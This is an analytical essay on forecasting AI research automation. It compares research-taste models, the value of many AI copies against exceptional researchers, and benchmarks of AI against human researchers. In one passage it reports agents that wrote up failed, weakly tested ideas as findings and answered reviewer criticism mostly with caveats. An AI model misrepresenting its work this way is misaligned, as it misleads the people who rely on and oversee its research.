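Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method to forecast the speedups for the milestones after SAR. They took 3.25 as the gap, reasoning that engineering would no longer be the bottleneck by then. Squaring it gave about 10, which they multiplied by the SAR's speedup of 25 to get 250 for a SIAR. A gap of 6.25 would have given nearly 1,000. For ASI, they estimated a further jump about 1.25 times the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. That would have multiplied the speedup by about 18, but they used 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which gave 2,000.

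The unit also depends on group size. If the best person at a lab of 100 is 2.9 times as good as the median, a SIAR must have about 24 times the median researcher's taste. At a lab of 1,000, where the best person is typically 3.9 times as good, it needs about 61 times. An AI with 40 times the median taste would be a superintelligent researcher at the smaller lab but not at the larger one.

### Can the scale go beyond humans?

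With a gap of 3.7, a SIAR is more than nine standard deviations above the median researcher. A commenter on the AI Futures model doubted that the scale means anything that far out, and did not know whether someone at that level could find research ideas 50 times better. In a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median, so a survey of colleagues can't test whether the scale holds there. AI Futures replied that the model includes a limit on taste, which slows its growth at high levels, and that the exponential pattern is a good approximation around the human range.

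Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for extending the scale because they see no sign that taste levels off among the best humans, and no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence. They speculate that among the people of a thousand Earths, or a million, someone would have about ten times the taste of today's best researcher, which is roughly how they picture a SIAR.

Their later figures don't support that picture. If each Earth had one lab of 1,000 people with the AI Futures distribution of taste, the best researcher across a thousand Earths would typically have about twice the taste of the best on one Earth, and the best across a million Earths about 3.3 times. So either the tail is heavier than the group now assumes, or a SIAR is much further beyond humanity than the best person from a million Earths. Kokotajlo and Lifland did call their idea highly speculative, and their main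 argument is that AI can draw on many more possible designs than human brains can.

Davidson's model similarly assumes that each additional standard deviation of human ability speeds up research by the same factor, however many are added.

The estimate depends heavily on whether each standard deviation multiplies a researcher's taste or adds a fixed amount to it. Suppose again that the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that an AI is above the best researcher by twice as many standard deviations as the best is above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies taste, the AI has 51 times the median researcher's taste and is about 14 times as good as the best human. If each adds a fixed amount, the AI has 9.1 times the median researcher's taste and is about 2.5 times as good as the best human. Both versions give the same values for the median and best researchers,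 the two people the survey of eight asked about.

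## Can many average researchers replace a few exceptional ones?

How much an AI would add to a lab depends on both the gap between the best and median researchers and how the researchers' skills combine into the lab's progress. If progress depends mainly on the typical researcher, thousands of copies of an AI at that level would add a lot, but they might add almost nothing if it depends mainly on the top three or four people.

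### The lab as an average

In the forecasting model from AI Futures, a lab's research taste is the mean taste of everyone who chooses experiments there, and AI replaces every researcher it surpasses. The model multiplies this mean by experiment throughput, which is how much experimenting the lab's coders and chips can support. So 10% better taste has the same effect as 10% more throughput.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers whose taste is lognormally distributed, as in the model, with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7. The lower 500 have an average taste of about 0.735 and the upper 500 about 1.453, so the lab's average is 1.094. This is above 1 because the best researchers are further above the median than the worst are below it. If an AI with median taste replaces the lower 500, the average rises to (1 + 1.453)/2, or about 1.226, which is a 12% improvement.

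If an AI with a taste of 3.7 replaces 999 of the 1,000 researchers, the average taste rises to almost exactly 3.7, about 3.4 times what it was. With Lifland's newer figure of 4 for the 99.9th percentile, the average rises by about 13% in the previous case and to about 3.6 times its original level in this one.

Most of the gain comes at the higher percentiles of research taste. An AI at the 16th percentile improves the lab's taste by only 2%, because the researchers it replaces contributed little, while one at the 84th percentile improves it by 46%. If AI did reach the median researcher's taste by September 2026, as it does in the median run that fits METR's evidence, its judgment had improved a leading lab's taste by only about an eighth by then.

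The AI Futures model assumes that many average researchers can't replace an exceptional one's research taste, because adding researchers of the same quality doesn't improve a lab's taste. A thousand copies of an AI choose experiments no better than one copy does. Extra workers help only by getting experiments coded sooner, and with sharply diminishing returns, since four times as much coding labor counts as about twice as much. AI Futures deliberately departed from an earlier model by Davidson and Houlden, which converted all gains in AI ability into extra parallel workers. AI Futures considers parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality".

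### When the best people set the direction

The averaging rule gives the best researcher very little influence. In the lab of 1,000, that person supplies 3.7 of about 1,094 units of taste, or a third of 1%. If an average colleague replaced them, the lab's taste would fall by about a quarter of 1%. Yet the best researcher may have chosen the approach that hundreds of others will work on for the next year.

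The commenter who doubted the model's scale far above the human range also raised this objection, arguing that top researchers must add more than their headcount times 3.7 because they can set research directions. One of the model's developers largely conceded the point, saying the group had intended to replace the mean but ran out of time. The developer said a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much compute each person and each AI had for experiments, and that the model doesn't really allow for human and AI taste complementing each other.

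Suppose instead that a lab's taste is the taste of its best member. The table compares this rule with the averaging rule and with an even mixture, in which the lab's taste is the square root of the product of the average and the best. Each figure is the lab's taste after the AI arrives, as a multiple of its taste before.

| AI's taste (median researcher = 1) | AI's position among the staff | Average counts | Even mixture | Best member counts |
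|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 84th percentile | 1.46 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 98th percentile | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3.7 | Equal to the best | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 7.4 | Twice as good as the best | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2 |

If a lab's taste depends only on its best member, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) with exactly the best researcher's taste would not improve it. The lab's taste would improve only once an AI surpassed the best person, and from then on every improvement in the AI's taste would count in full. If the lab's taste depends on the average of its members, AI would help as it improves, and the company would notice the benefits long before reaching the SAR milestone.

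In a real lab, the best researcher can decide that the company should pursue a certain approach but can't design every experiment that follows from it. Colleagues make those smaller choices, so their taste matters too. An AI as good as the best researcher could make all of the choices at once, so it would improve the lab even if the best human researcher was already setting the direction well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier estimate, that an all-star staff would speed up a real company 2.5 times, is between the results of the two rules. Applied to the same survey answer of 6.25, the averaging rule would give about 5.2 and the best-member rule would give 1. The later model therefore moved away from the idea that a few people matter most.

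Labs may be coming to rely more on exceptional researchers. Epoch AI expects that as research shifts toward managing AIs, people with deep research intuitions and years of management experience will see growing productivity gains. A top researcher who could once direct thirty people could then direct thousands of agents, and would make more of the lab's choices. An AI at the level of a median researcher would still be useful to that lab as a workforce, but its research taste would matter less.

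### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast how much a SAR would speed up AI software progress by estimating the effects of quantity and quality separately and multiplying them. They first considered a company whose staff have all become digital copies of themselves, each working 30 times faster. The chips are no faster, so each worker has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own time.

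To estimate how much that shortage slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, guessing that work at the leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% of normal speed with a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. Without the adjustment, a similar extrapolation from 0.6 would have given about 14.

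Kokotajlo and Lifland then gave the company 30 times as many workers. The extra workers could watch experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, put more thought into each design, and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. After brainstorming uses for parallel labor, they estimated the gain at a factor of 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. If 30 times as many workers produce a factor of 3, each doubling of the workforce adds about 25%.

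Making everyone as good as the best person contributed the factor of 2.5. Finally, they reduced the total for lost diversity, because the workers would mostly be copies of one another, with the same blind spots. They called this a wild guess and put the factor between about 0.25 and 0.95. The middle of that range is roughly 0.5, and 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 is about 26, their published total, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

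These numbers imply that nearly all of the gain comes from speed and quantity, which account for a factor of 21. Replacing a mixed staff with copies of its best member contributes a factor of only 1.25 (2.5 for talent times 0.5 for lost diversity). If the diversity factor were 0.4, which is still within the range, the loss would cancel the gain from talent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a much smaller loss for superhuman coders, a factor of 0.8 to 1, partly because copies with a shared blind spot could still ask a human colleague to check their work. That would not be possible at a company that had replaced all its human researchers.

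They also tried a longer breakdown, which gave a speedup of 417, but they thought this was too high and gave it little weight. In that breakdown, having many more researchers improved the company's research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, while having better ones improved it by a factor of 1.5 to 5. So in April 2025 they suspected that more thought could improve judgment at least as much as better thinkers could. Under the later averaging rule, more thought doesn't improve judgment.

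### What five lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each working 30 times as fast, replaced every employee at their company. The copies had the same abilities as the person they replaced, so a median researcher became 30 fast median researchers. The company would have 900 times as much research labor, and enough compute to run the copies on top of its normal supply for experiments.

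The researchers' answers suggested that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, and another thought 60 years of progress would take three. They also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. One who expected three years of progress in about four months thought ten years of progress would still take three or four years, while another expected the pace to pick up over time. Most thought the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

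The interviewees also disagreed about how much better research taste could get. One said that choosing experiments nearly optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and thought that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can be at it. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which case a company that thought harder about its choices might run more of the few very valuable ones. Their estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from 10–15% to a factor of five. If the first researcher is right, the gap between average and exceptional researchers is small for most purposes, and the number of researchers mainly affects how much work gets done.

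Forethought interviewed only five people, too few to settle the question, and found them through its interviewers' professional networks. The report describes their views as most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One interviewee also objected to the premise, saying that AIs would be much better than people at some things and worse at others, rather than matching each person's skills at higher speed.

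Kokotajlo and Lifland used the interviews to check their estimate of 26. They took the typical answer to be about 5 and doubled it, because the question covered all AI progress and about half of current progress comes from bigger training runs, which the copies wouldn't speed up. Then they multiplied by 2.5 to account for the effect of making everyone as good as the best, and got 24. They called the agreement between the two methods surprising.

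It depends on a deduction that they made in only one of them:

| Scenario | Four-factor method | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff, 30 copies each, 30 times faster | 21 | 10 |
| The same, with everyone as good as the best | 52 | 24 (published) |
| The same, after halving for lost diversity | 26 (published) | 12 |

The interview scenario copies every employee, so it keeps the company's existing diversity. Copying only the best researcher loses that diversity, and the interview method doesn't account for the loss. When the two methods are compared consistently, the four-factor method gives about twice the speedup in every row. The ranges are wide enough that a factor of two is not a serious conflict, but the match between 26 and 24 is little evidence for either number.

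### The cloning argument

Lost diversity also came up in a July 2025 online debate about *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper Davidson wrote with a philosopher to defend the idea of very rapid AI progress. The paper assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. A critic objected that running two AI systems in parallel is very different from hiring two researchers, because each new person brings different ideas, training and background, while each new AI is an identical clone.

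Davidson's co-author answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented machine learning researcher at a top lab. Would the lab gain more from a given number of copies of Ava than from hiring the same number of additional engineers? The copies would arrive with no new ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as engineers can. Hiring draws from a limited pool of talent, so the more people the lab hires, the further below Ava they will be on average. The co-author concluded that the number of AI researchers can be treated as growing roughly in proportion to compute.

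The critic agreed that a couple of extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. The critic said a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" that entrenched her blind spots and biases, and added that scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement, rarely from one genius.

The two sides partly disagree about scale, and the figures above suggest a break-even point. If a lab's taste is the average over its staff and Ava is at the 99.9th percentile, a staff of Avas has 3.4 times the taste of an ordinary staff. Groupthink would have to destroy about 70% of the value of their work before the lab would be better off with ordinary people, or 60% with Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 2.5. Both are large losses, but the lower end of their guess about diversity is a 75% loss, which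 would favor the ordinary staff in either case.

The reply also depends on Ava's copies becoming different from one another. After six months on different projects, two copies of a person would know different things and probably have different hunches. Copies of an AI that begins every task with the same weights and no memory of earlier tasks would not diverge unless the company gave them different information or further training. The reply is persuasive because Ava can retrain, but AI systems have had more trouble matching that ability than matching human coding ability.

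The critic's objection also raises a simpler problem, that research on a single question doesn't divide into separate tasks. The critic suggested that asking five instances of ChatGPT for research ideas probably won't produce final ideas that are five times as good. Davidson's co-author had answered a similar point by saying that copies would work on several tasks in parallel instead of trying to improve one answer. That works as long as there are enough separate tasks worth doing.

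### How duplicated ideas limit a crowd

The economist Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first, but a second research team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Everyone can already use the first copy. Extra researchers are useful only if the lab can divide the work among them, keep them from repeating one another and combine what they find.

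Copies of a model have highly correlated biases, which Trammell considers a severe limitation today. Trammell suggests this could matter even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, since a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Suppose a lab asks 100 median researchers to propose one experiment each, and the proposals vary in value as much as researchers vary in taste in the AI Futures model. If the proposals are independent, the best will typically be 2.9 times as valuable as the median proposal, so the group can produce an idea that any one member would rarely have. But if three-quarters of the variation is common to all the researchers, because they share the same habits and gaps, the best proposal will typically be only 1.7 times as valuable as the median, which is as good as the best of six independent proposals.

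Neither problem is necessarily permanent. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make a team of AIs more diverse than a human team of the same size, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. AI copies should also be easier to coordinate, since they can start with the same background knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once. Trammell argues that there would still be some limit at any given moment, and that raising it is itself a research problem.

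### What numbers can't reach

Diversity doesn't help if an idea is beyond everyone in the group. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to a program with apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of the apples. AI agents pick faster, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

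where λ is the share that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds new apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it affects the apples above their reach.

Suppose agents can find at most 60% of the possible improvements, and a person finds a tenth of whatever remains each week. A thousand agents might find their 60% in an afternoon, and the person would need nine weeks to overtake them. After that, the person would stay ahead no matter how many agents were added. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. They loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 would get stuck on a well-studied optimization problem after making as much progress as a professional would in a week to a month.

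They supported this with a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, and leading companies later adopted it for much larger models. Two improvements from AI systems reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIs, since Muon arrived in October 2024, when there was more left to gain. Each new AI system can also find harder improvements, as the apple-picking model assumes.

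The model treats people as a single group who can all reach the top of the tree, which overstates what most of them can do. If average researchers also have a limited reach, the argument applies to them as much as to agents, and no number of them would have found Muon. But reach may not be fixed. An average researcher can build on a colleague's partial result, so a group might gradually reach ideas that none of its members could have reached alone. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out of their basic model, though they acknowledge that in practice human discoveries allow agents to find more.

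### Quality, quantity and scarce chips

A good idea among a hundred proposals is useful only if the lab can identify it. Someone with good taste can pick it out, or the lab can run all hundred experiments and keep whichever works. Compute can therefore substitute for taste, and exceptional researchers are more valuable when failed experiments use more compute.

Many average researchers do well when each experiment takes little time and compute. In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a small model, with about five minutes on one chip for each attempt. Over two days it tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Karpathy said the changes were real improvements that manual work had missed, although they weren't groundbreaking research. A 3% success rate is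 fine when each attempt takes five minutes. A lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time, like the one in Epoch AI's example of the star researcher, could not work this way and would need someone who chooses experiments well.

The dispute about numbers and talent partly depends on how much AI research can be done with small experiments. A researcher in the Forethought interviews warned that some methods work only at large scale, such as training on human feedback, which works for GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which describes work by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This makes research taste more important, because many average researchers can't find such ideas by running many small experiments.

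Other evidence is less clear. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labor and compute are good substitutes under one version of their formula, but that each is of little use without the other under a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. The AI Futures developers are also very unsure how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200 times.

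Lifland expects faster progress after coding is automated than the model predicts, partly because companies with vast amounts of labor could also adapt by moving toward research that needs fewer chips. Forethought's interviewees suggested candidates such as better prompts and scaffolding. A company could assign thousands of average AI researchers to this kind of work and reserve its large experiments for whoever is best at choosing them.

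Trammell proposes a way to measure when adding more agents stops helping much. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the GPT-2 competition, and compare their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or slow one another down. The researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. To compare the effect of more agents with that of more capable ones, they could add a second set of groups with fewer agents from a stronger model and the same supply of chips for experiments.

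## Which humans do the tests compare AI with?

The reference humans in the milestones work at leading AI companies, where outside evaluators can rarely recruit. Evaluators instead compare AI with *baseliners*, people who do the same test tasks, usually for pay. The baseliners in the main tests of AI research ability have been contractors, academics, research fellows and former lab employees. A model that beats them has not necessarily matched a lab's median researcher, let alone its best.

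### Skilled people who are new to the job

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with 50% reliability, and defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Mythos Preview, a later model, managed at least 16 hours, which METR considered the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

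METR's baseliners, whose times set these task lengths, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They started each task with little background, as a contractor or a new hire would. An engineer who had helped write the code would already know where to look, so a task that takes a baseliner 16 hours might take a lab's best engineer four.

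Many of METR's tasks come from a collection called HCAST. In 2025, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the *Timelines Forecast*, noted that these tasks compare AI with "competent" people, not the best person working at a frontier lab. The trend in time horizons could therefore overstate progress toward a superhuman coder.

How much a time horizon measured against baseliners overstates progress depends on whether the gap between baseliners and top engineers changes with task length. If the best engineer is always four times as fast as the baseliners, a time horizon measured against that engineer would be a quarter as long but would grow at the same rate. Suppose instead that the two are equally fast on one-hour tasks, but that tasks taking baseliners 16 hours take the best engineer only four, because long projects depend more on knowing the code. An AI whose horizon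 grows from one hour to 16 hours measured against baseliners has doubled its horizon four times. Measured against the best engineer, the same AI's horizon has grown from one hour to four, so it has doubled only twice.

The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, because METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If weaker baseliners tend to fail the long tasks, the times for those tasks come from more skilled people than the times for short tasks, which makes AI progress look slower than it is.

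In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues ran a more direct comparison for METR. They gave 61 machine learning experts eight hours per attempt on seven research engineering problems, such as speeding up a small program that runs on a chip. The experts made 71 attempts, and AI agents worked on the same problems under equivalent conditions. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 equaled a strong solution from METR. About 82% of the experts' attempts scored above 0, and 24% reached 1 or more.

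The best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32. Wijk and colleagues got the 32-hour human score by combining separate eight-hour attempts by different people and keeping the best result, so at that length the agents lost to the best of about four people.

Those results are now out of date. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI, a task much like an RE-Bench problem. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. It doesn't estimate what the same researcher could achieve in a week, and it warns that the speedup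 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

RE-Bench also shows how hard it is to find the best person. According to Schwarz, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* treated a score of 1.5 as the level of the best human at these problems. But RE-Bench had only about ten expert attempts per problem, so the top score on each is the best of about ten recruits, while a superhuman coder has to match the best engineer in a whole company.

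### Experiments with a clear score

The 24 experts in *TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of experimental taste, were closer to a leading lab's staff. Their recent employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft Research, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and each had done research in the area of their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each expert then had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The median expert worked for 67 hours.

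Claude Opus 5.0 was about level with the best expert. Its compute multiplier was 1.29, meaning it needed somewhat less compute to reach the same score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.33. Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The "best expert" here is a composite, because a different person had the best attempt on each of the eight tasks. The reference human for a superhuman coder is also a composite, but each specialist in *TasteVal* is only the best of about three. The models' scores are averaged over six runs per task, so a model that ties with the best expert does better than a typical recruit.

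The experts faced some disadvantages that a lab's own researchers would not. They had to describe each experiment to an AI coding agent, and an AI monitor rejected about 5.6 descriptions per attempt, mostly for leaving out necessary details. The newest models had fewer than one rejection per run. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between their first ten hours of computing and their last ten, which suggests they were still learning how to direct the agent. Rejections used no computing time, so they may not have affected the scores much.

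The experts also had some better habits than Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

How far ahead Opus 5.5 is depends on the measure. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing, but its final results, measured as improvement over a naive solution, were only about 14% better than the best expert's. An average run cost $282, so a lab could buy about 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt.

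*TasteVal* provides little evidence about the rare inventions that make some researchers famous. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. About 72% of them combined published components, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a component substantially. If a lab's best researcher is valuable mainly for inventing one new method every few years, 67 hours of work will usually not reveal that value.

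### Judging proposals without an answer key

Nobody can score a research proposal automatically, so a test of judgment has to use people's opinions as the answers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from a fellowship program and a research center. On this Anthropic test, Fable 5 scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for human researchers.

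Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals. They then spent an hour in pairs discussing their disagreements and revised their ratings. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

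Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both ratings after the discussion and the ratings were at least two points apart. The final test has 92 such pairs. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

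So the human figure measures how often fairly junior researchers agree with one another about clear cases, not how often they are right. Suppose that one of two proposals is better, and that each researcher picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. To agree 77% of the time, they would each have to be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score only about 87%, because some of the researchers' answers used to score it would be wrong.

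The comparison also favors the people, because the answers come from researchers who talked to a colleague before deciding, while each model judged alone. It would be more accurate to say that models agree with these researchers less than the researchers agree with one another after discussion.

The models did poorly partly because they favored proposals that answered the question well, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it must have scored only about 25% on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. With only 92 pairs in total, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and every model except Fable 5 was statistically indistinguishable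 from guessing.

Another test of judgment, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared models with entire research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and the researchers scored them by how closely they matched what the same communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This standard rewards a model for predicting what people will do, so a proposal better than anything published could score badly.

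*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the ones that person had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Although the study is about social science rather than AI research, it separates study design from question choice, the two parts of research taste that *TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure in isolation, and its results are similar to theirs.

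### Researchers at their worst moments

Anthropic has also compared its models with its own researchers, who are much closer to the people named in the milestones. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It gave several Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

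Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision was known to be poor. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20%.

The overall comparison depends on how often researchers are about to take a detour. If a model wins 64% of the time at those moments and 20% of the time otherwise, it wins half of all comparisons only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions are detours. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that, so the result is consistent with a model whose judgment is worse than theirs on average. The result is still useful evidence that models are improving, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments.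 It also suggests that a researcher could avoid some mistakes by asking the model for a second opinion at the right time, if they knew when to follow it.

In another experiment, Anthropic had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, about ten times the roughly 80 hours that two people work in a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. As in *TasteVal*, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

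### The authors of unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a demanding standard by comparing an AI agent with people who had already spent months on the same question. Two teams had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One team of seven had studied the personalities that language models adopt, and one of four had worked on detecting when the data given to a model has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each research question, six days, $3,000 of model credit, and money for chips. The human authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

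They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its method after five. Both spent less than half their credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

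The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference standards are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The human papers might not have been accepted either. But this inconsistency matters mostly for borderline papers, and the AI papers were clear rejections.

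No person attempted either question alone in six days, which is a larger problem for ranking the agents. A new hire at a leading lab might also have failed. The agents fell well short of a team with months to work, but the test doesn't show whether they were better or worse than a median researcher with the same six days.

### Why one model can do well and badly

Differences between models only partly explain why these results look contradictory. Claude Opus 4.8 took three of the tests. In *TasteVal* its multiplier was 0.84, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best expert's. In *TASTE* its performance was indistinguishable from guessing. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues it wrote two papers that experts rejected.

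The tests differ in what the model can find out while it works. In *TasteVal*, a researcher learns the score of each attempt within minutes and can try something else, so a mediocre idea does little harm. In *TASTE*, the model has to decide which proposal is better without trying either. An agent writing a paper gets plenty of results, but no score showing whether it has answered the question.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had done only the version with a score, so they might have done worse without it too. AI also seems to judge ideas more easily when there is a fact to predict. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an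 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and sometimes outperformed human experts.

The human standards also differ. Opus 4.8 came close to the best of about three recruits who each worked for a week or two, but fell far short of teams that had worked for months. A fairly good junior researcher could have gotten both results, although one probably would not have stopped exploring after five hours.

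The results' implications for automation depend on how much of AI research resembles each test. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, tests with clear scores cover much of the work that matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known measure. A lab could find out more easily than an outsider by sorting its own recent gains into the two kinds.

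### Placing an AI at a percentile

None of these tests can show that an AI is better than a stated percentage of a lab's researchers. *TasteVal* comes closest, and a rough calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that taste varies among the recruits as much as AI Futures assumes it varies at a lab. The best of three recruits would then typically have 1.4 times the taste of an ordinary recruit, and Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times the best recruit, would have about 3.3 times. Its rank at a lab would depend on how ordinary recruits compare with the lab's median researcher:

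| Ordinary recruit's taste, compared with the lab's median researcher | Opus 5.5's percentile at the lab | Range implied by the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 99.8th | 88th to above the 99.9th |
| Half | 88th | 32nd to 99.6th |
| A third | 59th | 8th to 96th |

Recruits who had just left OpenAI or Google DeepMind probably belong near the top of the table. Recruits from universities may belong further down, if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that researchers at leading companies have much better taste than most. The same result could therefore mean that the model performs like an average member of staff or better than nearly everyone.

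A lab could remove this uncertainty by giving the test to its own researchers, chosen at random. Volunteers would be a biased sample, because the busiest and best people are the least likely to volunteer. The number of people needed rises steeply with the percentile being tested. If an AI beats all of 29 researchers, the lab can be 95% confident that it is above the 90th percentile. For the 99th percentile, it would have to beat 299. To be 95% sure that nobody in a staff of 1,000 is better, the lab would have to test 950 of them, because the one better person could be among those it left out. At $9,123 per attempt, testing people on a single task would cost about $265,000 for the 90th percentile, $2.7 million for the 99th, and $8.7 million for the best person.

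One attempt per person isn't enough, either, because some people will be lucky. If luck and skill contribute equally to the variation in results, an AI whose average score over many runs beats 90% of the human attempts is better than about 96% of the people. Each researcher would have to do several tasks, and the lab would have to decide how much each task counts. The researchers would also need their usual context and tools, apart from any AI that the milestone excludes, and the graders couldn't know which work came from the AI.

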